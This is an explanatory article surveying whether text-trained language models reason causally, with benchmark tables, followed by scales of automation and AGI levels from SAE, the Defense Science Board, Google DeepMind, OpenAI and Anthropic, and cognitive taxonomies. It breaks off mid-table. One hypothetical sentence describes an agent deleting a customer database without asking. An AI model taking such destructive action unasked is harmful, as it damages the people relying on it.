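The theorem also doesn't prove that a model trained on text is limited to rung 1. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that it does, calling virtually all current language models "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". A few lines earlier, the paper correctly states that the limit applies without "supplementary causal knowledge". Text is full of such knowledge. Medical journals report randomised trials, repair manuals explain what happens when you turn a valve, and court judgments discuss what would have happened if a driver had braked. A text model only observes these sentences, but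 they describe interventions and counterfactuals, which are on rungs 2 and 3.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, called this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist can infer this effect from measurements in many towns, given suitable assumptions, while a language model can get it from an encyclopedia.

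They made the idea precise with a "meta model", whose ordinary observations answer rung 2 questions about another model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, and national wealth is a plausible cause of both. If a text describes this causal structure, a reader who has only observed the text can tell that handing out chocolate won't produce more laureates.

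Zečević and colleagues didn't think this made language models causal. They conjectured that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error, so the model would be reciting the fact like a parrot. They admitted that proving this would require tracing the causal facts behind the training text, which they considered infeasible in practice, so they tested how often models answered correctly instead.

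One test had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got 100%. An earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have seen the questions. On another test, with six questions that used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six.

GPT-4 can hardly have remembered what quabs cause. It must have applied a pattern that works for any words, which is more than reciting a fact. The pattern itself is probably common in text, as a defender of the parrot view could point out, but people also learn rules of reasoning from examples, and we don't usually call them parrots.

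Part of the dispute is about what "causal" means. At one point the paper counts a model as causal on a question if it gives the right rung 2 answer, wherever the answer came from. By that definition, a parrot is causal on every question it gets right. Elsewhere the paper suggests that understanding means learning from the physical measurements, a standard that most people who know that mountains are cold would not meet.

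The parrot argument also fits the models of 2023 better than today's agents, which act as well as read. An agent that changes one line of a program, runs it again and checks the output has done an experiment. A model in reinforcement learning also does an experiment when it tries an answer and gets a score. These experiments provide rung 2 information about programs and puzzles, though not about drugs or prices. *RAudit* (January 2026) still described the debate over causal parrots as open.

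### Recent test scores

Much of the testing uses CLadder, a benchmark from 2023. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes it as about 10,000 problems spread over Pearl's three rungs. *Caliper* (2026) gave CLadder problems to small language models, first as written and then with the variable names hidden. A model that reasons from the structure of a problem should do equally well both times. These are the percentages of right answers for three of the models, with the original names and then with hidden names:

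| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 49.4 → 52.8 | 64.8 → 58.6 | 53.8 → 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 → 48.8 | 61.8 → 52.0 | 56.8 → 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 → 49.8 | 58.4 → 51.2 | 55.6 → 54.4 |

Across all five models tested, hiding the names lowered scores by 7.6 percentage points on intervention questions and 2.7 on counterfactual ones. This gives the parrot view some support, since familiar words were helping the models. But the results don't fit the idea that questions get harder with each rung. With the original names, all three models in the table did worst on association, the lowest rung, where they scored about as well as guessing yes or no.

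A newer benchmark, from *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives the opposite order. It has 4,145 short passages, each with one question per level, and each question has five possible answers. For a passage about a heart patient with a blocked artery, the questions are what caused the lack of blood to the heart, what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and whether finding the blockage at the first screening would have reduced the damage.

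| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

These scores are from models given no worked examples. With a few examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score rose to 77.5%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap between models and people may be smaller now.

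Every model in the table, and the human group, scored lower at each higher level. But METER's lowest level tests whether a model can identify a cause that the passage states or implies. This is already causal information, unlike Pearl's association, so the scores can't show that models master association before intervention. The scores are also averages, so they don't show whether the higher skill depends on the lower one. Testing that would require knowing how often a model answered the counterfactual question about a passage correctly when it got the cause wrong.

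The results count against the parrot view. Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that three strong models judged causally unrelated without reading the passage, so remembered facts about those pairs can't explain most of the right answers.

Careless reading seems to be part of the problem. In about half of its wrong answers to counterfactual questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose a claim with no basis in the passage. When the researchers pointed out the relevant sentences to a model, scores rose by 4.6 points on counterfactuals, 2.5 on interventions and 3 on finding causes. Some of the drop in scores on the higher rungs may therefore come from models relying on what they already believe, rather than from an inability to reason about counterfactuals.

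How hard a rung looks also depends on the questions used to test it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that modern models often answer almost all simple questions about misleading correlations correctly. It therefore adds harder rung 1 questions, for example on regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Pearl orders questions by the information they need, and a question that needs little information can still be difficult.

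*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* makes a more basic criticism of tests like CLadder. They supply all the information a model needs and check whether it reaches the right answer. In real decisions, someone first has to judge whether the evidence supports a causal claim. A model could do well on CLadder and still advise the shop to double its prices based on old receipts. *ACED-Bench* (October 2026) comes closer to testing this judgment by evaluating how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

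## Levels of automation and levels of AGI

Engineers were ranking machines by how much of a job people hand over to them before Pearl proposed his ladder. Since 2023, AI companies have used similar scales to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

### Ten levels of automation, six levels of driving

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of automation. Engineers usually quote them in a later, simpler wording, which goes roughly like this:

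| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
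| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose an undersea robot has to get round a wreck. At level 3 it offers its operator two or three routes. At level 6 it picks a route and sets off unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. At level 10 it picks a route and sets off without consulting the operator.

The same route-finding program could run at every level from 4 to 10. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. Each step up the scale takes some control away from the operator, whether or not the robot is any better at finding routes. The scale therefore ranks systems by how much is at stake, since a bad route-finder is more dangerous at level 10 than at level 4.

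The best-known scale of this type is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current version of a standard that the engineering body first issued in 2014. Its six levels depend on what the car's system does and what remains for the person in the driver's seat:

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
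|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Drives, by supervising constantly |
| 3 | Conditional | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High | Drives under limited conditions | Doesn't have to take over |
| 5 | Full | Drives under all conditions | Doesn't have to take over |

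At some of these steps, the higher level includes the lower one. A level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 system controls both. A level 5 system can drive in all conditions, including the limited ones in which a level 4 system can drive. The main change from level 2 to level 3 is that the system drives instead of the person, since systems at levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, according to SAE International.

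The standard's levels don't rank cars by how well they drive. A driverless shuttle that circles an airport at walking pace is at level 4, while a car that can steer itself across a continent is at level 2 if its owner has to watch the road throughout. The levels aren't an order of acquisition either, because they don't predict which will reach the market first.

A higher level of automation isn't always safer. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) describes a paradox in driving. Lane-keeping and cruise control deal with the frequent, minor hazards, so drivers get less practice, but they still have to take over at a moment's notice in the rare, difficult situations. The paradox appears when drivers lose their skills faster than engineers can automate the hazards that drivers used to handle.

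### The objection from the Pentagon's advisers

The US Department of Defense paid for many studies of levels of autonomy, which the armed services used to plan their drones and other unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board is a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, and its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) calls such levels counter-productive and recommends abandoning them.

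The Board's first complaint was that a machine is rarely at one level. A surveillance drone might take off by itself, but an operator might choose its route and an analyst might interpret its video. These functions can run at the same time with different divisions of labour, and the divisions can change during a mission. A level can therefore describe a single function, such as take-off, but not the whole drone.

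The Board also thought that planners had misread Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. The planners had treated his levels, which are ordered by stakes, as a roadmap of increasingly difficult engineering targets. Projects then concentrated on giving the machine more functions and neglected the displays and controls that show operators what it is doing. According to the Board, this led to brittle designs with gaps that the services had to fill with extra staff.

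Another problem was that the highest level encouraged commanders to fear machines beyond anyone's control. The Board replied that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no soldier is fully autonomous either.

It recommended that designers decide function by function what the computer should do. The computer's role could differ between a vehicle's operator and a mission commander, and between take-off and landing. Designers would also have to consider what each improvement might make worse. For example, software that finds the best possible route in expected conditions may perform poorly when something unexpected happens.

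Defenders of levels think the critics went too far. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that two of them, Kaber and Endsley, have refuted the criticisms, including the Board's. One of their arguments is that levels give a precise meaning to "semi-autonomous", which could otherwise describe almost any computer-controlled machine.

Specialists were still divided over levels of automation in a 2018 journal issue that Kaber himself summarises, so "refuted" seems too strong. Endsley found levels useful, but only as one variable in a broader model. Miller thought they could reveal some causes of good and bad human performance, but that they left out details designers need. Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Naikar, much like the Board, objected that they ignore how the division of work changes over time.

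The defenders have some experimental evidence. A pooled analysis of earlier studies found that more automation improves performance and reduces people's workload while it works, but that performance suffers more when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether it applies to complex workplaces, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the pair hadn't properly tested it. If the effect is real, the degree of automation (DOA) helps predict how people will perform.

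Kaber would use levels early in design, when designers are sketching which jobs a person or a machine could do. For detailed design, he suggests considering a more descriptive version that predicts how the system will perform at each level. He combines levels with other methods in both phases, and relies on those methods when designers test prototypes. His recommendation doesn't conflict with the Board's main complaint, which was about using levels as a plan for what to build next.

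### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The driving levels were a model for Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind. But the paper separates how well a system performs, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how much people leave it to do. The first two make up a grid:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
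|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | (none) | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
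| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

(Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the first version.)

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill being tested. To count as competent at writing English, for example, a system has to do at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English.

For a single task, the levels are ordered by difficulty, measured against human performance. Each level includes those below it, since a program that plays chess better than 90% of skilled players also plays better than 50% of them. Unlike a strict hierarchy from reflexes to planning, the scale does not describe which abilities depend on which others.

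The percentiles are hard to apply. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. Under their own definition, they should have compared it with people who can draw, a much higher standard. They added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users didn't know how to word their requests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully.

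The general column is even harder to apply. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but the paper doesn't specify which tasks count or what proportion is "most". It says the proportion is likely to be very high, though probably not 100%, and expresses hesitation about adopting a rule such as 90%.

Any such rule can produce strange rankings. Imagine a benchmark with ten tasks, of which a system has to reach the required percentile on nine:

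| | Tasks 1–8 | Task 9 | Task 10 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99th percentile | 40th | 40th | Emerging |
| System B | 50th percentile | 50th | 10th | Competent |

System A is better at nine of the ten tasks but is rated one level lower. A missing skill near the bottom of ConsScale has a similar effect. Morris and colleagues partly address this by recommending that developers publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks, in effect a profile. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and similar models to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

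*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), criticise treating generality as either "narrow" or "general". They propose five levels instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied these are. This seems an improvement, because a system that handles all office work but no mathematics fits neither category well.

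The number of performance levels is also a choice. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses three: Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI. Google DeepMind has continued its own work with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides cognition into separate abilities. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, there is still no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so the company whose models are being rated still makes these decisions.

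### Metacognition as an entry requirement

ConsScale puts self-recognition at level 7, well above planning, but Morris and colleagues make some self-knowledge a condition for entering the general column. They call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality and say that physical abilities only add to it.

They suggest testing three of these abilities. The first is learning new skills, which a general system needs because its developers can't prepare it for every task. The second is knowing when to ask for help, which requires the system to judge its own limits fairly accurately. For instance, if a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. The third is predicting what other people know and want, which some psychologists classify as social cognition instead.

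The word "prerequisites" suggests enabling dependence, and the argument about preparing for every task supports that reading for learning. But the definition of the general column lists learning new skills among the tasks, which makes learning an inclusion. The paper doesn't specify whether a system must pass particular metacognitive tests to count as general, so it is unclear whether a model that did all other intellectual work at an expert level, but couldn't tell when it was likely to be wrong, would refute the claim about prerequisites or just not count as general.

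### Capability unlocks autonomy

For autonomy, the paper has a separate scale with six levels. Each has a level of capability that would probably make it work:

| Autonomy | Division of work | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | (none) |
| 1. Tool | AI automates minor parts of a task | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
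| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The autonomy levels are ordered by stakes, like Sheridan and Verplank's. The link between the two scales is a loose form of enabling dependence. Better AI "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that people could successfully use it at those levels, but they can still choose lower ones. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive will need one that doesn't. A superhuman chess program can likewise be used only as a training partner, which is autonomy level 3.

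General systems can become consultants at a lower level of capability than narrow ones because their abilities are uneven. A model that is only Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarising documents, so a person can consult it for that task.

"Levels of AGI" suggests that the top three levels of autonomy may work well only if the AI has the metacognitive skills to know when to ask for help and to understand the people it works with. An agent that programs well can still delete a customer database if it misunderstands a request and doesn't ask a question first.

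*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates the two scales more sharply and treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, independent of its capability. The two positions are compatible, because the table doesn't rule out giving a system more autonomy than its capability supports. A company can give a mediocre chatbot full control of its bank account today, although the table implies that the results would probably be bad.

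The separate scale also answers part of the Defense Science Board's objection. It describes how people and AI work together, and designers can choose a different level for each task. But it still has a top level called "fully autonomous", which the Board thought no system could reach.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed its staff a scale of its own on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported it two days later, citing a company spokesperson, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced:

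1. **Chatbots:** AI with conversational language
2. **Reasoners:** human-level problem-solving
3. **Agents:** systems that can take actions
4. **Innovators:** AI that can aid in invention
5. **Organizations:** AI that can do the work of an organization

Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes a post on X from 23 July in which OpenAI said it was developing levels to track AI progress and called them "a work in progress". The post didn't name or define the levels, so their names and definitions come from press reports. Quartz adds that OpenAI declined to comment further and that its leaders might change the levels after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

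The reports also give stricter definitions than the document does. According to PYMNTS, a reasoner solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate, and an agent can spend several days acting for its user. The choice of definition strongly affects whether AI counts as having reached a stage.

Goldman (2024) notes in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI isn't on the list, even though the company exists to build it and defines it as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match that definition to Exceptional AGI on their scale, but it has no obvious place on OpenAI's.

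The steps on the scale also differ in kind. Reasoners need more skill than chatbots, so that step raises the difficulty, while agents mainly add autonomy, which raises the stakes. Organisations add scale and coordination. The levels apparently follow the order in which OpenAI expected to reach them, since it told staff that it was at level 1 and approaching level 2. We can compare that order with what happened.

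### Did the stages arrive in order?

The answer depends on whether we use the loose wording or the strict one. This table gives an early example that arguably meets the loose wording of each stage, and a later one that comes closer to the strict wording:

| Stage | Early example | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Reasoners | (none) | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| 3. Agents | ChatGPT with plugins, March 2023 | Agents for tasks of a day or more, 2026 |
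| 4. Innovators | FunSearch, December 2023 | OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, October 2026 |
| 5. Organisations | ChatDev, July 2023 | Port of Bun to Rust, July 2026 |

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, two months after the staff meeting. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and the model was much better than earlier ones at mathematics and science questions. o1-preview is the natural starting point for stage 2.

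By then, language models could already take actions. From March 2023, plugins let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services. If agents are loosely defined as "systems that can take actions", they came before reasoners.

The ability to act for several days took longer to develop. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about three and a half hours. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days. On the strict wording, agents therefore came well after reasoners, and most people would still want a success rate higher than one in two from an assistant they leave alone for days.

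Innovation also has an early example in FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. It used a language model to write short programs and an automatic scorer to keep the best ones, a machine version of Dennett's generate-and-test. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, while the largest set known before had 496. The language model was a long way from doctorate-level reasoning, but it could produce thousands of bad ideas because the scorer discarded them.

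One could fairly defend OpenAI's order by arguing that stage 4 is about general systems, while FunSearch was narrow, useful only where people can write a scorer. Later evidence fits this argument better. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. On this reading, reasoners, agents and innovators arrived in the order on the list.

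AI systems could coordinate before they could invent. In ChatDev, a research project from July 2023, copies of a language model played the chief executive, programmer, tester and other staff of a small software company, and passed their work to one another until they had a simple program. The models could neither reason like someone with a doctorate nor invent anything of note. In July 2026, many agents working together ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. This was a far bigger job, but it still needed little invention because the existing program already showed what each part had to do.

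Neither example did all the work of an organisation, which also has to decide what to make, find customers and pay taxes. Full stage 5 may well arrive last, even if it doesn't depend on stage 4. The two stages look like separate abilities, since many organisations, such as bus companies and payroll offices, run for decades without inventing anything, and a mathematician can invent alone. A partial order would put them side by side.

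### How much of its research Anthropic leaves to Claude

The newest scale of this type measures how far AI has taken over AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it as a diagram in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the diagram runs from people writing all the code, through simple chatbots, to systems that could train themselves.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic grades its research and development work by automation level. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic says that less than 1% of its AI research and development was at this level in February 2026, and 26% in August.

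This again ranks by stakes. It is close to level 4 of Google DeepMind's autonomy scale, where the AI leads and a person guides it. Reporting a share of the work also avoids the mistake the Defense Science Board complained about. Anthropic doesn't have to assign Claude a single level, because Claude can lead one project, help with another and have no part in a third.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the projects. A model might rate Claude as having led a project when a researcher had made the important decisions in a conversation the model had no access to. The ratings would be more convincing if outsiders rated a sample of the same projects and got similar results.

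Claude became more capable during those six months, but even if the ratings are accurate, part of the rise may have come from researchers becoming more willing to let it lead. If a researcher stops choosing each experiment and only reviews the results, the project can move up a level without any change in the model.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If it referred to working time and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the slowest part of the process still limits it. According to The Decoder, that part at Anthropic in June was people reviewing code.

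## Cognitive taxonomies with two or three layers

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* gave a general system one overall rating, such as Emerging or Competent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026 by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at the same company, divides intelligence into ten faculties and scores a system on each. Like several other recent schemes, it sorts capabilities into a few broad layers, leaves most pairs of capabilities unranked, and reports a profile rather than a single rating.

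### Eight basic faculties and two composite ones

| Faculty | Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Basic | Taking in images, sound or text |
| Generation | Basic | Producing text, speech or actions |
| Attention | Basic | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Basic | Gaining knowledge or skills |
| Memory | Basic | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Basic | Drawing valid conclusions |
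| Metacognition | Basic | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Basic | Planning, resisting habits, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Composite | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Composite | Interpreting social information and responding to it |

The last two are composite because they apply several basic faculties together. Someone fixing a leaking tap, for example, has to see where the water comes from, remember how taps work, plan the steps and carry them out. A dinner guest who notices that the host is yawning, works out that it's time to go and thanks them politely uses perception, reasoning and speech.

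The boundary between the layers isn't sharp. Working memory, such as holding a subtotal during a calculation, is classed as basic because it comes under executive functions. But Burnell and colleagues note that it involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning, which makes it sound like a composite. They also say that knowledge of one's own abilities could count as a special case of knowledge about the world.

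The paper says that the basic faculties "build on one another" but doesn't specify which builds on which. Its main hypothesis is that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. For instance, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects. The paper adds that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

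This rules out much less than a ladder does. Even if each composite faculty required all eight basic ones, which is more than the paper claims, the order would permit 259 of the 1,024 possible profiles. A strict ladder of ten rungs would permit only 11.

### Measuring a system against people

The proposed evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

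Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They recognise that tools can prevent a test from measuring the intended ability. If a system looks up the date of a battle online, for example, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory of history.

They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would fall below the median on every faculty. If the system were just above the median on each, nearly everyone would therefore outscore it on at least one. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the share below the median on all ten would be larger, but it would reach half only if the same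 people were in the bottom half every time.

The paper illustrates its profiles with three hypothetical systems. To get better tests, Google and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it named the five faculties where tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes an entry that won a prize for executive functions. In one of its games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a "critical mistake", and then continued building. The taxonomy lists noticing errors and correcting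 them as separate abilities, and here the model did the first without the second.

In a second set of games, players had to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but went on testing worse ones until about turn 13. Five people who tried the games found them trivial, but Google DeepMind's plan uses a much larger, representative sample for comparison. zxsimon doubts that scores on such games predict how well a model does real work.

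*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, reports its author's own results for seven models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first at 0.58. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and online commenters accused another winning entry of being AI-generated. Together, these entries do not provide a profile of any model across the ten faculties.

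*CogGym* (2026) compares models with people more broadly, though it doesn't test this taxonomy. It gave 50 language models 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning that psychologists had already run on people. On text experiments, the best model's answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two halves of the human participants matched each other with an R² of 0.93. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but progress was slower than on mathematics and coding. Not all of the gap is a weakness, because a model that avoids a common human mistake also matches people less well.

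### Three layers based on human development

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of the capabilities that tests require, to make failures easier to diagnose. A model that fails a reasoning test may reason badly, or it may have forgotten one of the premises.

The team started with topics that recur in textbooks on cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for the main theories and tests of each topic. The team merged overlapping topics and dropped those with no equivalent in a language model, such as fine motor control. They ended up with 14 domains containing 91 subskills, and defined each domain by behaviour that a tester can observe. "Emotion", for example, covers recognising and responding to emotional information, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

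| Layer | Role | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Take in, select and keep information | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Organise that information into language, inferences and ideas about minds | Language meaning, language use in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind |
| Integrative | Coordinate several other capabilities | Metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

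Two criteria determine a domain's layer. The first is developmental precedence, an order of acquisition. For instance, researchers can measure attention and memory in infants, while people keep getting better at difficult planning problems into early adulthood. The second is functional support, which is close to enabling dependence. Capability A supports capability B if using B typically draws on A. For example, judging someone who broke a vase usually involves theory of mind, because it matters whether they meant to. When the two criteria pointed to different layers, the team gave more weight to functional support.

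Metacognition is in the integrative layer because it coordinates other capabilities. A model that checks its own proof has to keep the proof in memory, follow the reasoning and decide which step looks weak. The placement is partly true by definition, since a system can't monitor its thinking if it does no thinking. But metacognition doesn't need everything in the lower layers. A weather program can attach accurate probabilities to its forecasts without recognising anyone's emotions.

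Fang and colleagues proposed the layering but didn't test it. They say that their process "does not independently validate" the dependencies, and that language models needn't develop as people do. They also describe "ability inversion", in which models do well on advanced tasks but make mistakes in basic ones such as counting. Inversions don't refute the taxonomy, because the word "typically" in the definition of functional support allows for exceptions, but they do make the layers a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

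The team did test the taxonomy as a way to classify papers. Three language models labelled papers from four major AI conferences held between 2023 and 2025, and a fourth model settled 8,583 difficult cases. Of the 31,505 papers screened, 15,934 were about language models. Two human experts also labelled a sample of 50 papers. Agreement between raters was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the labels fairly consistently, but it isn't evidence that the layers are in the right order.

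About 22% of the papers directly studied language meaning and 21% studied reasoning, compared with 3% for metacognition. Nearly all of the 482 metacognition papers covered monitoring, such as whether a model can tell when it is wrong. Only 82 covered metacognitive knowledge, which includes what a model knows about its own abilities.

Researchers often study theory of mind and social reasoning together. Both were direct subjects of 62 papers, compared with about two expected by chance. Fang and colleagues note that this association doesn't show that either capability depends on the other.

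### A hierarchy made of correlations

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped most major clinical tests of human intelligence.

CHC theory arranges cognitive abilities in a hierarchy with three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes these as general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Induction, for example, is a narrow ability within reasoning.

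Psychologists arrived at these groups by giving many different tests to many people and looking at which scores rise and fall together. The method, called factor analysis, treats each score as partly the result of a shared ability and partly the result of something specific to the test. Take two vocabulary tests that have correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with a person's verbal knowledge. If verbal knowledge is all they share, their correlation with each other will be

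0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Now compare the first vocabulary test with a puzzle test that has a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning. Suppose that general intelligence is the only link between the two broad abilities, with correlations of 0.8 with verbal knowledge and 0.7 with reasoning. The correlation between the tests is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

Psychologists infer from patterns like this one that the two vocabulary tests belong together, and that the puzzle test belongs to another group with a weaker link to the first.

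None of this shows that one ability needs another. People who read a lot tend to know more words and more history, so vocabulary and history scores rise together, but someone can learn history from films. The method can also miss real dependencies. Everyone who takes a test has to be awake, but since they all are, being awake explains none of the differences in their scores.

"Above" therefore means "more general" here, which is not what it means on a ladder. Reasoning is above induction much as dogs are above terriers in a classification of animals. General intelligence is at the top because it summarises what all the scores have in common, not because people acquire it last or find it hardest.

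The groups also come from differences between people, and AI systems may differ from one another in other ways. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, and the list has a single entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, score storage and retrieval separately. This suits language models because they can recall facts from training without being able to store new ones.

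### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains

The definition leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as touch, smell and movement. Each of its ten domains is worth 10 points, and 100 points would count as AGI. These are the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in October 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
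| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
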